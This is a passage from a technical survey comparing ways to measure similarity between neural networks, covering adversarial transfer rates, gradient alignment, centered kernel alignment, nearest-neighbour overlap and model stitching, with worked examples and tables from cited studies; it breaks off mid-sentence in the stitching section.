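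The experiments in *TRS* fit this. On MNIST, under PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.1, ensembles trained only for low alignment had 0.0% accuracy, while ensembles trained for both low alignment and smoothness had 93.0%. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.01, the figures were 0.0% and 50.5%. Reduced transfer explains only part of the gap, because the smoothness penalty also shrinks gradients, which makes each member harder to fool on its own. The bounds also rest on extreme values over every possible input, which nobody can measure for a real network, so they give the direction of each effect but not its size.

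### How much the source's smoothness adds

Networks adversarially trained with a very small budget are better sources than ordinary networks, but a large budget makes them worse. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explain this as a trade-off between smoothness and alignment with ordinary targets. They measured smoothness by the largest curvature of the loss around each image, averaged over images. As the training budget grew, curvature fell steeply and then levelled off, while alignment kept falling. Transfer rose while curvature was falling steeply and dropped once curvature had levelled off.

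The team then trained source models with many methods and correlated their transfer rates with alignment and smoothness. They computed each correlation for one fixed target and one attack budget, so differences in sensitivity between targets can't affect it. The table gives their results for two CIFAR-10 targets. The last column is the share of variance in transfer that a linear regression on both factors explains.

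| Target | Attack budget | Correlation with alignment | Correlation with smoothness | Variance explained by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 4/255 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 92% |
| VGG-16 | 8/255 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 91% |
| VGG-16 | 16/255 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 89% |
| DenseNet-121 | 4/255 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 88% |
| DenseNet-121 | 8/255 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 77% |
| DenseNet-121 | 16/255 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 77% |

At the smallest budget, transfer mostly measures alignment. At 16/255, alignment explains only about a third of the variance for DenseNet-121 (a correlation of 0.585, squared), and smoothness accounts for much of the rest, as the βε² term would suggest. The shift was weaker on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where the correlation with alignment stayed between 0.72 and 0.86 at all budgets. The source model's accuracy was only weakly related to transfer on either dataset.

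Training choices can change the transfer rate across most of its range. With ResNet-50 as the target and a budget of 8/255, an ordinary source on CIFAR-10 had a transfer rate of 80%. Heavy use of CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another, lowered it to 20%. Combining two methods that favour flat loss surfaces raised it to 99%. Some of this variation reflects real differences in alignment, since augmentation generally reduced alignment. But the two-way rates used to compute SAT also depend on the source's smoothness, and comparing training regimes can't separate the two effects.

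Zhang's results also qualify Demontis and colleagues' advice to prefer simple, smooth source models. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples from networks trained with sharpness-aware minimization usually transferred better than those from networks with smoother input gradients, but the order was reversed on ImageNette.

### Sources that transfer to nearly everything

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) studied the same effect with targeted attacks on ImageNet, using ResNet-50s with different amounts of adversarial training as sources. For each of 1,000 images, they chose a wrong label at random and ran a 300-step attack with a budget of 16/255. The table shows how often the target gave the chosen label. The training budgets limit the length of the whole perturbation, so they are not on the same scale as the attack budget.

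| Target | Ordinary source | Training budget 0.1 | Training budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Attacks transferred better to every target the team tried when the source ResNet-50 was slightly robust. Even CLIP became much easier to fool, although it learned to match images with captions instead of assigning ImageNet labels. Measuring similarity by raw transfer rate would therefore make the slightly robust ResNet-50 seem closer to VGG-16, ViT and CLIP than an ordinary ResNet-50 is.

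Springer and colleagues think this similarity is real. They argue that the features of slightly robust networks overlap with those of every ordinary network, while ordinary networks share fewer features with each other. To test this, they altered one image until the source network's representation of it resembled that of a second image, then measured how similar the two images' representations were in the target network. For VGG-16, the average cosine similarity rose from 0.33 with an ordinary source to 0.53 with a slightly robust one, and fell back to 0.33 with a strongly robust one. For ViT, it was 0.07 with an ordinary source and peaked at about 0.21.

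The rise in cosine within each target supports their view, but the experiment has no baseline for unrelated images. With an ordinary source, the cosine was 0.53 for CLIP and 0.33 for VGG-16, even though targeted attacks succeeded a hundred times less often on CLIP. CLIP's representations of any two photographs may have a high cosine. The experiment also can't rule out Zhang's explanation, because a smoother source would produce perturbations that transfer better even if it had no more shared features than an ordinary one.

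In the opposite direction, Springer's team found that examples made on ordinary networks did not transfer to networks with strong adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training generally reduced gradient alignment with ordinary targets, though a very small training budget was an exception in one comparison. A robust source can therefore become more similar to its targets on one behavioural measure, transfer rate, and less similar on another, gradient alignment.

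### Comparing gradients directly

Researchers who only want to measure similarity can compute gradient alignment directly and average it over images. The calculation takes one gradient per image from each network, ignores gradient size, needs no perturbation budget and gives the same value in both directions. Zhang and colleagues note that angles between gradients also obey the triangle inequality, unlike SAT. For the classifiers that used u, u + v and v, the middle classifier is 45° from each of the others, which are 90° apart, so it can be close to both without violating the inequality.

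An average cosine of 0.05 between two networks' input gradients is far above chance, because random directions in a space of 150,528 pixel values have cosines of about 0.003 in magnitude. But to first order, a transferred attack then has only a twentieth of the effect of a direct attack.

Noise lowers the cosine too. Suppose two networks' gradients each consist of the same signal plus independent noise. In a space with many dimensions the noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the signal, so

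cos θ ≈ ‖signal‖² / (‖signal‖² + ‖noise‖²)

If two networks share their whole signal, their cosine is 0.5 when the noise is as long as the signal and 0.1 when it is three times as long. One remedy is to use the agreement between two training runs of the same design as a ceiling. If runs of each design have a cosine of 0.5 with each other and the two designs have a cosine of 0.3, the corrected value is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. This treats everything that varies with the random seed as noise, which is reasonable for comparing designs but not for comparing two particular networks.

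Training an ensemble for the lowest possible cosine similarity between its members' input gradients would make those gradients point in opposite directions, so *TRS* penalises the absolute value of the cosine instead. This suits ensemble training, but as a similarity score, the absolute value would give the highest score to a pair of networks in which each attack on one helps the other classify correctly.

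Saliency maps have the same defect in a stronger form. A basic saliency map shows the absolute size of each gradient entry, to indicate which pixels the output depends on most. Two networks whose gradients differ only in sign therefore have identical maps, even though the same change to a pixel would push their outputs in opposite directions. Taking absolute values also raises the cosine expected between unrelated maps. If the gradient entries follow independent normal distributions, that cosine is about 2/π, or 0.64, instead of 0. A raw cosine of 0.7 between saliency maps may therefore be very weak evidence that two networks are similar.

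### Comparing boundaries directly

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured decision boundaries without using the gradient formula. They moved in a straight line from each test image until a model's predicted label changed, and recorded the distance. The difference between two models' distances along the same line is their inter-boundary distance. The lines ran towards an adversarial example, the nearest image of another class, or a random input.

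On MNIST, for most pairs of models and all three kinds of line, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the image. This held even between a logistic regression and a neural network. An attack therefore needs to go only slightly past the source's boundary to cross the target's too. The distances also explain why adversarial training gave little protection against transfer in this experiment. It increased the average gap between boundaries in the direction of adversarial examples from 0.32 to 0.63, but the source's boundary was 1.64 from the image, and the attack could move the image by up to 5.

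Gradient noise hardly affects the inter-boundary distance when it is measured along a line to another image or a random input, because neither line depends on a gradient. This makes the distance useful in cases of gradient masking, where a defence makes the gradients unreliable but leaves the boundary roughly where it was. Direct attacks on such a network fail and its gradients align poorly with those of other networks, yet adversarial examples from other networks still fool it. The inter-boundary distance would show that the boundary has barely moved. Noise in the source network's gradient still matters along the adversarial line, because it changes the line's direction.

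Testing only one direction per image can also hide differences between networks. Tramèr's team searched for many perpendicular perturbations that each fooled the source network. For two fully connected networks, they found an average of 44 per image, of which 25 also fooled the target network. For two convolutional networks, they found 15, of which only 2 transferred. The ordinary one-step attack transferred between the convolutional networks 68% of the time, so these networks shared the steepest direction on most images but few of the other directions.

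Some transfer doesn't depend on a source network. In another experiment, Tramèr and colleagues shifted images of 3s and 7s along the difference between the two classes' average images. Accuracy fell from 98% to 39% for a linear model, from 99% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from nearly 100% to 76% for a convolutional network. This weakness comes from the data, so any networks that separate these classes in the usual way will share it.

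The team also built a dataset on which transfer fails. On ordinary images of 3s and 7s, a linear and a quadratic model were both over 98% accurate, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. The team then gave two central pixels values of opposite sign in every 3 and of the same sign in every 7. A linear model can't use this pattern, because neither pixel is informative alone, but a quadratic model can multiply the two values and identify the class from the sign of their product. After training on the new images, both models still had adversarial examples, but these didn't transfer between them.

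This shows that models can be accurate but vulnerable without sharing their adversarial examples. It also supports transfer as a measure of similarity, because the models relied on different features of the same images and their transfer rate reflected that difference. Prediction agreement on ordinary images would probably not have revealed it.

### Adversarial transfer and knowledge transfer

If adversarial transfer shows that two networks have learned similar things, it should also predict how useful one network is for the other's task. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested this with two measures in *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability*. Knowledge transfer here means keeping a trained network fixed and training a small layer on top of it for a new task.

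Their measure α₁ divides the effect of a transferred attack on the target's output by the effect of a direct attack with the same budget, and averages this ratio over inputs. The division corrects for the target's sensitivity, so both targets in the example of P and Q would score 0.6.

The measure α₂ depends on the directions in which an attack on the source changes both networks' output vectors. Liang's team scale the two changes for each input to length 1, multiply every entry of one by every entry of the other to form a matrix, and average the matrices over inputs. α₂ is the square root of the sum of the average matrix's squared entries. It is high if a given change in the source's output consistently goes with a given change in the target's, even if the networks have different labels.

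Both measures lie between 0 and 1, but a network's α₂ with itself can be below 1. If its output changes are spread evenly over k perpendicular directions, its α₂ with itself is 1/√k, or about 0.32 for ten directions. An α₂ of 0.24 between ten-class networks may therefore be closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

The two measures have a fuller version that uses the strongest attack on each input, the strongest attack perpendicular to it, and so on. Liang and colleagues prove that this version determines how closely the networks' gradients can match after the best linear adjustment of their outputs. If the networks are smooth enough, a close match in gradients implies a close match in outputs, possibly on slightly shifted data, and the reverse also holds.

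In their image experiment, the team took five networks trained on CIFAR-10 and trained them on STL-10, another ten-class image dataset. They also made adversarial examples on a ResNet-18 trained on STL-10 and tested these examples on the five networks.

| Network | Accuracy after knowledge transfer | α₁ | α₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 28.3% | 0.346 | 0.189 |
| LeNet | 45.7% | 0.324 | 0.215 |
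| AlexNet | 55.1% | 0.337 | 0.205 |
| ResNet-18 | 76.6% | 0.538 | 0.244 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.9% | 0.614 | 0.234 |

The two ResNets score highest on both measures and learn the new task best. Among the other three networks, α₁ is nearly the same, while accuracy varies by almost a factor of two. The reference network was also a ResNet, so the result could reflect shared architecture and ResNets being better image classifiers. For four language models trained on different kinds of text, ordering the models by α₁ gave the same ranking as ordering them by accuracy after transfer, but the reported correlation between α₁ and the transferred models' confidence was only 0.27. The link is plausible, but these experiments are too small to establish its strength.

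A noisy gradient in the source model weakens the transferred attack and lowers α₁, while a noisy gradient in the target weakens the direct attack in the denominator and raises it. The proof that α₁ can't exceed 1 assumes the best possible direct attack, and real attacks fall short of that. Demontis and colleagues saw ratios above 1 in a related setting, where the attacker alters training data instead of test images. Noise is more likely to lower α₂, because it makes the output changes less consistent from one input to the next.

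### Variation between images

Average transfer rates also obscure large differences between inputs. In a second experiment, *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* trained 101 copies of VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their starting weights. It used one copy to make 100 adversarial examples from each of 100 images, then tested them on the other copies. On average, 36% transferred. The standard deviation was 0.45 over all examples but 0.19 among examples from the same image, so most of the variation came from the choice of image.

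If roughly four fifths of the variance lies between images, as these figures imply, the true standard error is about 4 percentage points, compared with about 0.5 if the 10,000 examples are treated as independent. Reducing it requires more images, because extra attacks on the same images barely help.

The same researchers then compared two source networks that differed only in their starting weights, using matched attacks on the same images. The outcomes for the two sources matched in 80% of cases, meaning that the attack transferred from both or from neither. Most of those matches were attacks that fooled no target from either source, and excluding them lowered the agreement to 27%. The attack stops close to the source's decision boundary, so a stronger one would probably have produced more agreement. Still, two networks can have similar average transfer rates even when their attacks transfer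 on different images.

### Correcting a transfer rate

The simplest correction is a random-noise baseline, in which the experimenter adds random perturbations of the same size to the same images and counts the target's errors. In the early MNIST experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, the error rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for transferred examples than for noise, and only that difference could be a sign of similarity. The class-average shift of Tramèr and colleagues suggests a stricter baseline, because it shows how well a perturbation can fool the target when it is built from the data without any knowledge of the source model.

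Another correction is to divide the number of adversarial examples that fool both networks by the number that fool the source, which excludes attacks that failed on the source. The remaining images may be unusually easy to attack, so the baselines should use the same images.

Neither step removes the target's sensitivity. For that, the rate needs comparison with a direct attack on the target. If T is the transfer rate, N the error rate under noise and D the success rate of the direct attack, a corrected score is

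(T − N) / (D − N)

The correction can reverse a ranking, as two invented targets show:

| | Ordinary target | Robust target |
|---|---|---|
| Transferred attack (T) | 30% | 24% |
| Random noise (N) | 5% | 2% |
| Direct attack (D) | 95% | 40% |
| Corrected score | 28% | 58% |

The raw rate is higher for the ordinary target, but the robust target is fooled by a much larger share of the attacks that could have fooled it. The score is unreliable when direct attacks do little better than noise, and it is too high when masked gradients weaken the direct attack.

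None of these divisions corrects for a source network whose adversarial examples fool almost any target. A slightly robust network may itself be easy to fool, yet its examples may still transfer widely. Reporting transfer rates in both directions at least exposes the problem, because a large gap between them suggests that the networks differ in smoothness or sensitivity, which is a reason to check gradient alignment.

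Several budgets are necessary because the choice of a single budget can produce almost any ranking. In the P and Q example, a budget below 0.56 fools neither target, one between 0.56 and 1.67 fools only Q, and a larger one fools both. The score tracks alignment most closely at small budgets, but few attacks succeed there, so smaller budgets require more images.

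## Centered kernel alignment and nearest-neighbour overlap

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) and mutual nearest-neighbour overlap compare two networks using only their activations on the same inputs, without an attack or gradients. Because the neurons of different networks don't correspond, both indices start from how close together or far apart each network places the images.

### Calculating linear CKA

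Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA as a way to compare networks. The usual, linear version has three steps:

1. For each network, write the activations of one layer as a matrix with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. Subtract each column's mean. Call the centred matrices X and Y.
2. Take the dot product of every pair of rows in X, which gives a table K of similarities between inputs. Do the same for Y to get a table L.
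3. Multiply the two tables entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two tables:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√Σ Kᵢⱼ² · √Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

This is the cosine between the two tables when each is read as one long vector. It can't be negative for tables built this way, so it runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose the inputs are pictures of a black cat, a white cat, a black dog and a white dog. Network A has a species neuron, which outputs 2 for cats and 0 for dogs, and a colour neuron, which outputs 2 for black animals and 0 for white ones. After centring, the four rows are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Network B has the same two neurons, but its species neuron responds three times as strongly, so its rows are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). Each table has sixteen entries, four for each kind of pair:

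| Pair of pictures | Entry in A's table | Entry in B's table |
|---|---|---|
| A picture with itself | 1 + 1 = 2 | 9 + 1 = 10 |
| Same species, different colour | 1 − 1 = 0 | 9 − 1 = 8 |
| Different species, same colour | −1 + 1 = 0 | −9 + 1 = −8 |
| Different species and colour | −1 − 1 = −2 | −9 − 1 = −10 |

The products sum to 4 × (20 + 0 + 0 + 20) = 160, A's squares sum to 32, and B's squares sum to 1,312. CKA is 160 / √(32 × 1,312) ≈ 0.78.

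### Invariances

Rotating or reflecting a network's activations, which includes reordering its neurons, doesn't change their dot products, so it doesn't change CKA. Multiplying all activations by the same number or adding a constant to a neuron doesn't change CKA either, because the division removes the multiplier and centring removes the constant. Stretching a single direction does change CKA, as the example shows, even if the next layer undoes the stretch.

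Kornblith and colleagues accepted this on purpose. They proved that an index unaffected by invertible linear transformations gives the same score to all full-rank representations once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, because a linear transformation can then turn any such representation into any other. They also argued that how much a representation varies along a direction carries information, since networks trained from different random seeds develop similar directions of high variance.

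Their main evidence was a matching test on ten copies of a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. For each layer in one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another and checked whether it was at the same depth. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time. The best result for SVCCA, which keeps each network's main directions of variation and then finds the linear combinations of them that correlate best across networks, was 15.1%. In transformers, however, every index they tried did reasonably well. The test shows that CKA can tell layers apart, but comparison with transfer rates depends on the different task of telling networks apart at the same layer.

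An older relative of CKA, representational similarity analysis (RSA), comes from neuroscience and correlates two tables of dissimilarities between inputs, often by rank.

### Why a few directions dominate

CKA can also be written in terms of each network's principal directions, the perpendicular directions along which its activations vary. If λᵢ is the variation along direction i in the first network, μⱼ is the variation along direction j in the second, and cᵢⱼ is the correlation between the inputs' positions along the two, then

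CKA = Σ λᵢ μⱼ cᵢⱼ² / (√Σ λᵢ² · √Σ μⱼ²)

Linear CKA weights each direction in a representation by its variance, and its denominator squares these variances. A direction with ten times the standard deviation of another has a hundred times the variance, so a few high-variance directions can determine nearly the whole score.

In network B, the species direction has nine times the variance of the colour direction. A third network with B's species neuron but no colour neuron would have a CKA of 0.99 with B, even though it couldn't distinguish a black cat from a white one. A and B contain exactly the same information, but their CKA is only 0.78.

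A few directions also dominate CKA in real networks. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) compared vision and language models on ImageNet pictures and their captions in *Back into Plato's Cave*, and found that three directions accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA. The remaining directions contained more than noise, since each model ordered inputs along them consistently.

Duplicate neurons have the same effect as stretching. Nine copies of the species neuron are equivalent to one that responds three times as strongly. If one network has nine copies of the species neuron and another has nine copies of the colour neuron, their CKA is 0.22, and it tends to zero as the number of copies grows. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves in general that duplication alone can drive linear CKA to zero. Noise that the rest of the network ignores can also lower CKA. According to *Discovering alternative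 solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), adding enough noise to a copy of a k-dimensional representation lowers its CKA with the original to about √(k/n) or less, where n is the number of inputs. For ten dimensions and 1,000 inputs, √(k/n) is 0.1.

### Moving a few points

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when someone copies a set of activations and shifts part of the copy in one direction. If the shift is large enough, that direction outweighs all the others. For a single shifted input x, CKA between the original and the copy tends to

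‖x‖² / (average ‖x‖²) · √D / (n − 1)

The lengths refer to centred activations, and D is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², which estimates how many directions the activations effectively use. D is 2 for network A and about 1.2 for network B. With 10,000 inputs, D = 100 and a shifted input of average length, the limit is 0.001, even though 9,999 of the inputs haven't moved.

Davari's team confirmed this on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, using the last hidden layer's activations for 10,000 training images. CKA collapsed when they moved one image's activations a large distance, or a whole class's activations a much smaller distance. They moved the class in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries of a linear classifier, so the classifier was more than 90% accurate on both the original and the moved activations, even though CKA between them fell to nearly zero.

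They also retrained a network to change the CKA between its own layers while keeping its outputs the same. Its accuracy went from 85.9% to 85.5% when they made all layers look alike, and to 85.4% when they made them look as different as possible. They could also make the grid of CKA scores resemble a Christmas tree. When they inspected one of the retrained networks, they found that part of a single class had moved away from everything else, as in the theorem, although the training objective did not specify this.

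These experiments show that CKA can change without a loss of accuracy, but not that it usually does. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that such shifts may never occur in many applications. Their retraining experiment also concerned layers within one network and measured accuracy only on ordinary images, so the retrained networks may well have differed in their adversarial examples. But outliers do occur without tampering. They cite earlier work in which a few dominant images caused the high CKA between late layers of large networks. Scaling every activation vector to the same length would limit the effect of a single outlier, but not the effect of a shifted class.

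### Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap

A measure that looks only at each input's surroundings is much less sensitive to outliers. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used one to argue that networks converge on a shared representation as they become more capable. For each input i, they list the k inputs closest to it in the first network, N_A(i), and the k closest in the second, N_B(i). The mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the average share of entries that the two lists have in common:

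overlap = (1/n) · Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Huh et al. (2024) chose nearest-neighbour overlap for *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* after finding only a very weak trend in alignment between models with CKA. CKA counts all pairs of inputs, including unrelated ones, and they saw little reason to care whether two networks agree on how similar an orange is to Bill Gates.

The four animal pictures show how far the two indices can disagree. The table below describes each network by the strengths of its species and colour neurons, and k is 1.

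| First network | Second network | CKA | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 and 1 | 3 and 1 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 1.1 and 1 | 1 and 1.1 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 3 and 1 | 1 and 3 | 0.22 | 0 |

In the first pair, both networks place the black cat nearest to the white cat, so the neighbours match although the distances differ. In the second pair, the geometry is almost the same, but the small difference makes the black dog the black cat's nearest neighbour in one network. If k is 2, the overlap is 1 in every row, because the black cat's two nearest neighbours in each network are then the two pictures that differ from it in one respect.

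CKA is a global measure because every pair of inputs contributes to it, and distant inputs can contribute a great deal. Neighbour overlap is local and depends only on the order of distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that stretching distances unevenly while keeping their order leaves every neighbour list intact but can lower CKA. An outlier also has little effect on neighbour overlap. If one of 10,000 inputs moves far away and each list holds k = 10 neighbours, that input's list may change completely, and the ten or so inputs that had it on their lists each lose one neighbour. The overlap then falls from 1 to about 0.9998.

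A drawback of nearest-neighbour overlap is that the score depends on k and on the number of inputs. At a fixed k, adding inputs brings the nearest neighbours closer, so the score depends on finer distinctions. Koepke and colleagues measured the overlap between a vision model and a language model with k = 10, and found 0.135 with 1,024 captioned images and 0.008 with 15 million. The score was stable when k grew in proportion to the number of inputs. Scores for pairs of models of the same kind, such as two vision models, stayed much higher, between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. Image classifiers are closer to this case, but their overlap scores are still comparable only at the same k and the same number of inputs.

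The two indices can give similar rankings. Huh et al. compared 78 vision models and found that most of the representational measures they tried were highly correlated with one another.

### Choosing the layers

Comparing every layer of one fifty-layer network with every layer of another gives 2,500 similarity scores, but a comparison with transfer rates needs one number. Huh and colleagues take the highest score, since they don't know in advance which layers will match. *Measuring Domain Shifts using Deep Learning Remote Photoplethysmography Model Similarity* (2024), a study of networks that estimate a person's pulse from video, averages the scores over matching layers, which works only if the layers correspond one to one. A third option is to use the score for a single fixed layer, usually the one just before classification.

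Taking the highest score across layers favours deep networks, because more layers give more chances of a high score by luck. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed this with layers of random numbers, whose highest CKA rose with the number of layers. An average that includes early layers will make most pairs of networks look similar, because those layers tend to be alike whatever the network has learned. Kornblith's team found similar early layers in networks trained on different datasets. Davari's team found fairly high CKA between the early layers of a normally trained network and those of an untrained one, though the filters in those layers looked nothing alike.

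The layer before classification seems the best one to compare with transfer rates, because an altered image can change the label only by changing this layer's activations.

### Too few inputs

CKA is above zero even for unrelated networks. This is partly because an input's similarity with itself is always positive, so the diagonals of the two networks' similarity tables match even if the other entries don't.

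Shi and colleagues give the exact chance level, meaning the average CKA after someone shuffles the inputs of one network so that the rows no longer correspond:

chance level of CKA = √(D_A · D_B) / (n − 1)

D_A and D_B are the two participation ratios. For the first pair of animal networks, the chance level is √(2 × 1.22) / 3 ≈ 0.52, which makes their score of 0.78 much less impressive. The formula also makes the implications of Davari's theorem more serious, because moving one input of average length far enough lowers CKA to exactly the chance level.

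Wide layers and small samples increase the bias. If two networks produce independent random activations with equal variance in every neuron, their CKA is about d / (n + d), where d is the number of neurons and n is the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, that is 0.09 for 100 neurons and 0.5 for 1,000 neurons. Real activations vary along fewer effective directions than there are neurons, so the bias is usually smaller, but it still differs between networks. The chance level of neighbour overlap is k / (n − 1) for every network, or about 0.01 with ten neighbours and 1,000 inputs.

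One solution is a debiased estimator. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) uses one that sets the diagonals to zero and computes it in small batches because the activations of a whole dataset take too much memory. Debiased CKA has a chance level of zero, and Shi's formula for its spread gives a typical deviation of only 0.0014 with 1,000 inputs.

Gröger and colleagues use a more general correction. They shuffle the inputs of one network many times, recompute the score each time, and take the value τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. If s is the original score, the calibrated score is (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. This has the same form as the corrected transfer rate, but the baseline comes from shuffled inputs instead of random noise. If the reported score is a maximum over layers, the maximum has to be recomputed after each shuffle.

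The correction changed their conclusions. It lowered the correlation between the language model's ability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the global geometry. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports a related pattern, in which convergence weakens as the test requires closer agreement on distances.

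Shi and colleagues object that the correction can itself produce such a result. The threshold τ for a maximum tends to be set by the layer with the highest chance level, which may not be the layer where the networks match best. In one family of language models, calibration turned a positive trend with size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). The trend kept its sign with Huh's preprocessing and a fixed layer, either halfway through the network or at the end. Debiased CKA avoids the problem because its chance level is zero in every layer. Debiased CKA at a layer chosen beforehand therefore looks safer than a calibrated maximum for comparing networks of different widths and depths.

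### Choosing the inputs

Similarity scores depend on which images the networks see, even after correction for chance. In *Training objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024) computed linear CKA for all pairs of 64 vision models on 23 datasets, including everyday photographs, textures and medical images. For supervised models, they typically used the layer before classification. For each pair of datasets, they then correlated the models' pairwise scores on one with those on the other. A high correlation means that model pairs that are relatively similar on the first dataset are also relatively similar on the second.

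How consistent the scores were across datasets depended mostly on the training objective. They were fairly consistent for self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels. For models trained to classify images or to match them with text, consistency varied widely with the choice of datasets. Architecture and model size seemed to matter little. Scores varied most for pairs of models with intermediate average CKA and were stable for pairs with a very high or very low average.

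The effect of the objective is hard to isolate because the models' objectives, training data and sizes are related. The correlation also depends on how much the scores vary within a group. Image-text models were the most similar to each other, and if their scores lie in a narrow range, small changes between datasets can reorder them. The first version of the study called the objective "the most crucial factor", while the published one, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, calls it "a crucial factor".

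Most research on transfer rates uses supervised classifiers, one of the groups with unstable rankings. The images used to compute CKA may therefore affect whether it appears to predict transfer between these classifiers. The fairest choice is the images that the attack starts from. Repeating the comparison on a second dataset would show how much the result depends on the first dataset.

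## Stitching one network onto another

CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap compare the geometry of two networks' representations, but they don't show whether either network could use the other's. Stitching tests this by joining the early layers of one network to the late layers of another and measuring how well the hybrid classifies images.

### The procedure and the penalty

The network that supplies the early layers is the front network, A, and the one that supplies the late layers is the end network, B. The procedure has four steps:

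1. Freeze all the weights of both trained networks.
2. Run images through A as far as layer l.
3. Pass the activations through a new connecting layer s, and feed the result to B in place of the output of its layer m.
4. Fit s on training images, then measure the hybrid's error on test images.

The connecting layer has to be simple, or it could learn the task by itself. It is usually a linear map. In convolutional networks this is a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same linear map to the channels at every position in the image. Between two layers of 64 channels, it has 4,096 weights and 64 offsets. It can mix channels but can't move information from one position to another.

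Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define the stitching penalty as

penalty(A → B) = min over s of L(B₍>m₎ ∘ s ∘ A₍≤l₎) − L(B)

Here A₍≤l₎ is A up to layer l, B₍>m₎ is B after layer m, and L is the error rate. If B alone has 8% error and the hybrid has 10%, the penalty is 2 percentage points. If A alone has 6% error and the reverse hybrid, with B in front, has 11%, the penalty in that direction is 5 points. The penalty can be negative, because good early layers can improve a weak end network.

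Like the transfer rate, the stitching penalty can depend on which network is stitched onto which. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues that two representations are functionally similar only if stitching works in both directions, since one may have discarded information that the other keeps. Using the larger of the two penalties, 5 points here, would follow that rule.

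The four animal pictures show how the penalty differs from CKA. Networks A and B have a CKA of 0.78, but the penalty is zero because a connecting layer can triple A's species value. The network with B's species neuron but no colour neuron has a CKA of 0.99 with B. If B's task is to name both species and colour, stitching that network into B gives an error of 50%, because the hybrid must guess the colour. There is no penalty if the task is to name only the species.

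### Early results

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). Their end network was AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier with a 43% error rate on ImageNet. The front networks had a similar design but different training data: ImageNet, Places (a collection of scene photographs), or both. The table gives the penalties in percentage points, computed from the reported error rates.

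| Joined at convolutional layer | Front trained on ImageNet | Front trained on both | Front trained on Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| 5 | 7 | 9 | 22 |

Without a trained connecting layer, the error was above 99%, as expected if the channels of different networks don't correspond. The early layers were interchangeable regardless of the training data, while the later layers were more specific to the task.

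Bansal and colleagues found smaller penalties in newer networks. They trained pairs of CIFAR-10 classifiers that differed only in their random seed, including ResNets of several sizes and a vision transformer, and joined each pair at many depths. The error rose by at most about 3 points. Networks trained on disjoint sets of images gave similar results. As a control, they used an untrained front network, and the penalty was high in the later layers but low in the first few. A low penalty in the first layers is therefore weak evidence of similarity.

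In several comparisons by Bansal and colleagues, the penalty was small although CKA was low. Between a supervised ResNet-18 and one trained by SimCLR, a method that learns from images without labels, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, but the penalty never exceeded 3 points. Early layers trained on 25,000 images lowered the error of an end network trained on 10,000. CKA between networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images fell as low as 0. They conclude that such representations differ mainly in directions that don't matter for classification.

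Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, deliberately produced the same kind of disagreement. They stitched a network to itself with a connecting layer that initially changed nothing, then trained that layer to lower CKA while keeping the hybrid accurate. CKA fell below 0.7, but accuracy hardly changed. For comparison, stitches between separately trained ResNets had an average CKA of 0.92 with the end network's own activations.

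In the opposite direction, *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows theoretically that kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA, can bound the error after stitching. As the animal example shows, such a bound must allow a large error even at a CKA of 0.99 when the task depends on a low-variance direction.

### Fitting the connecting layer to the task or to the activations

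The connecting layer can be fitted in two ways, and the choice changes the results. Task training adjusts s to minimise the hybrid's classification loss. Direct matching ignores the task and minimises the distance between the translated activations and the ones B itself produces:

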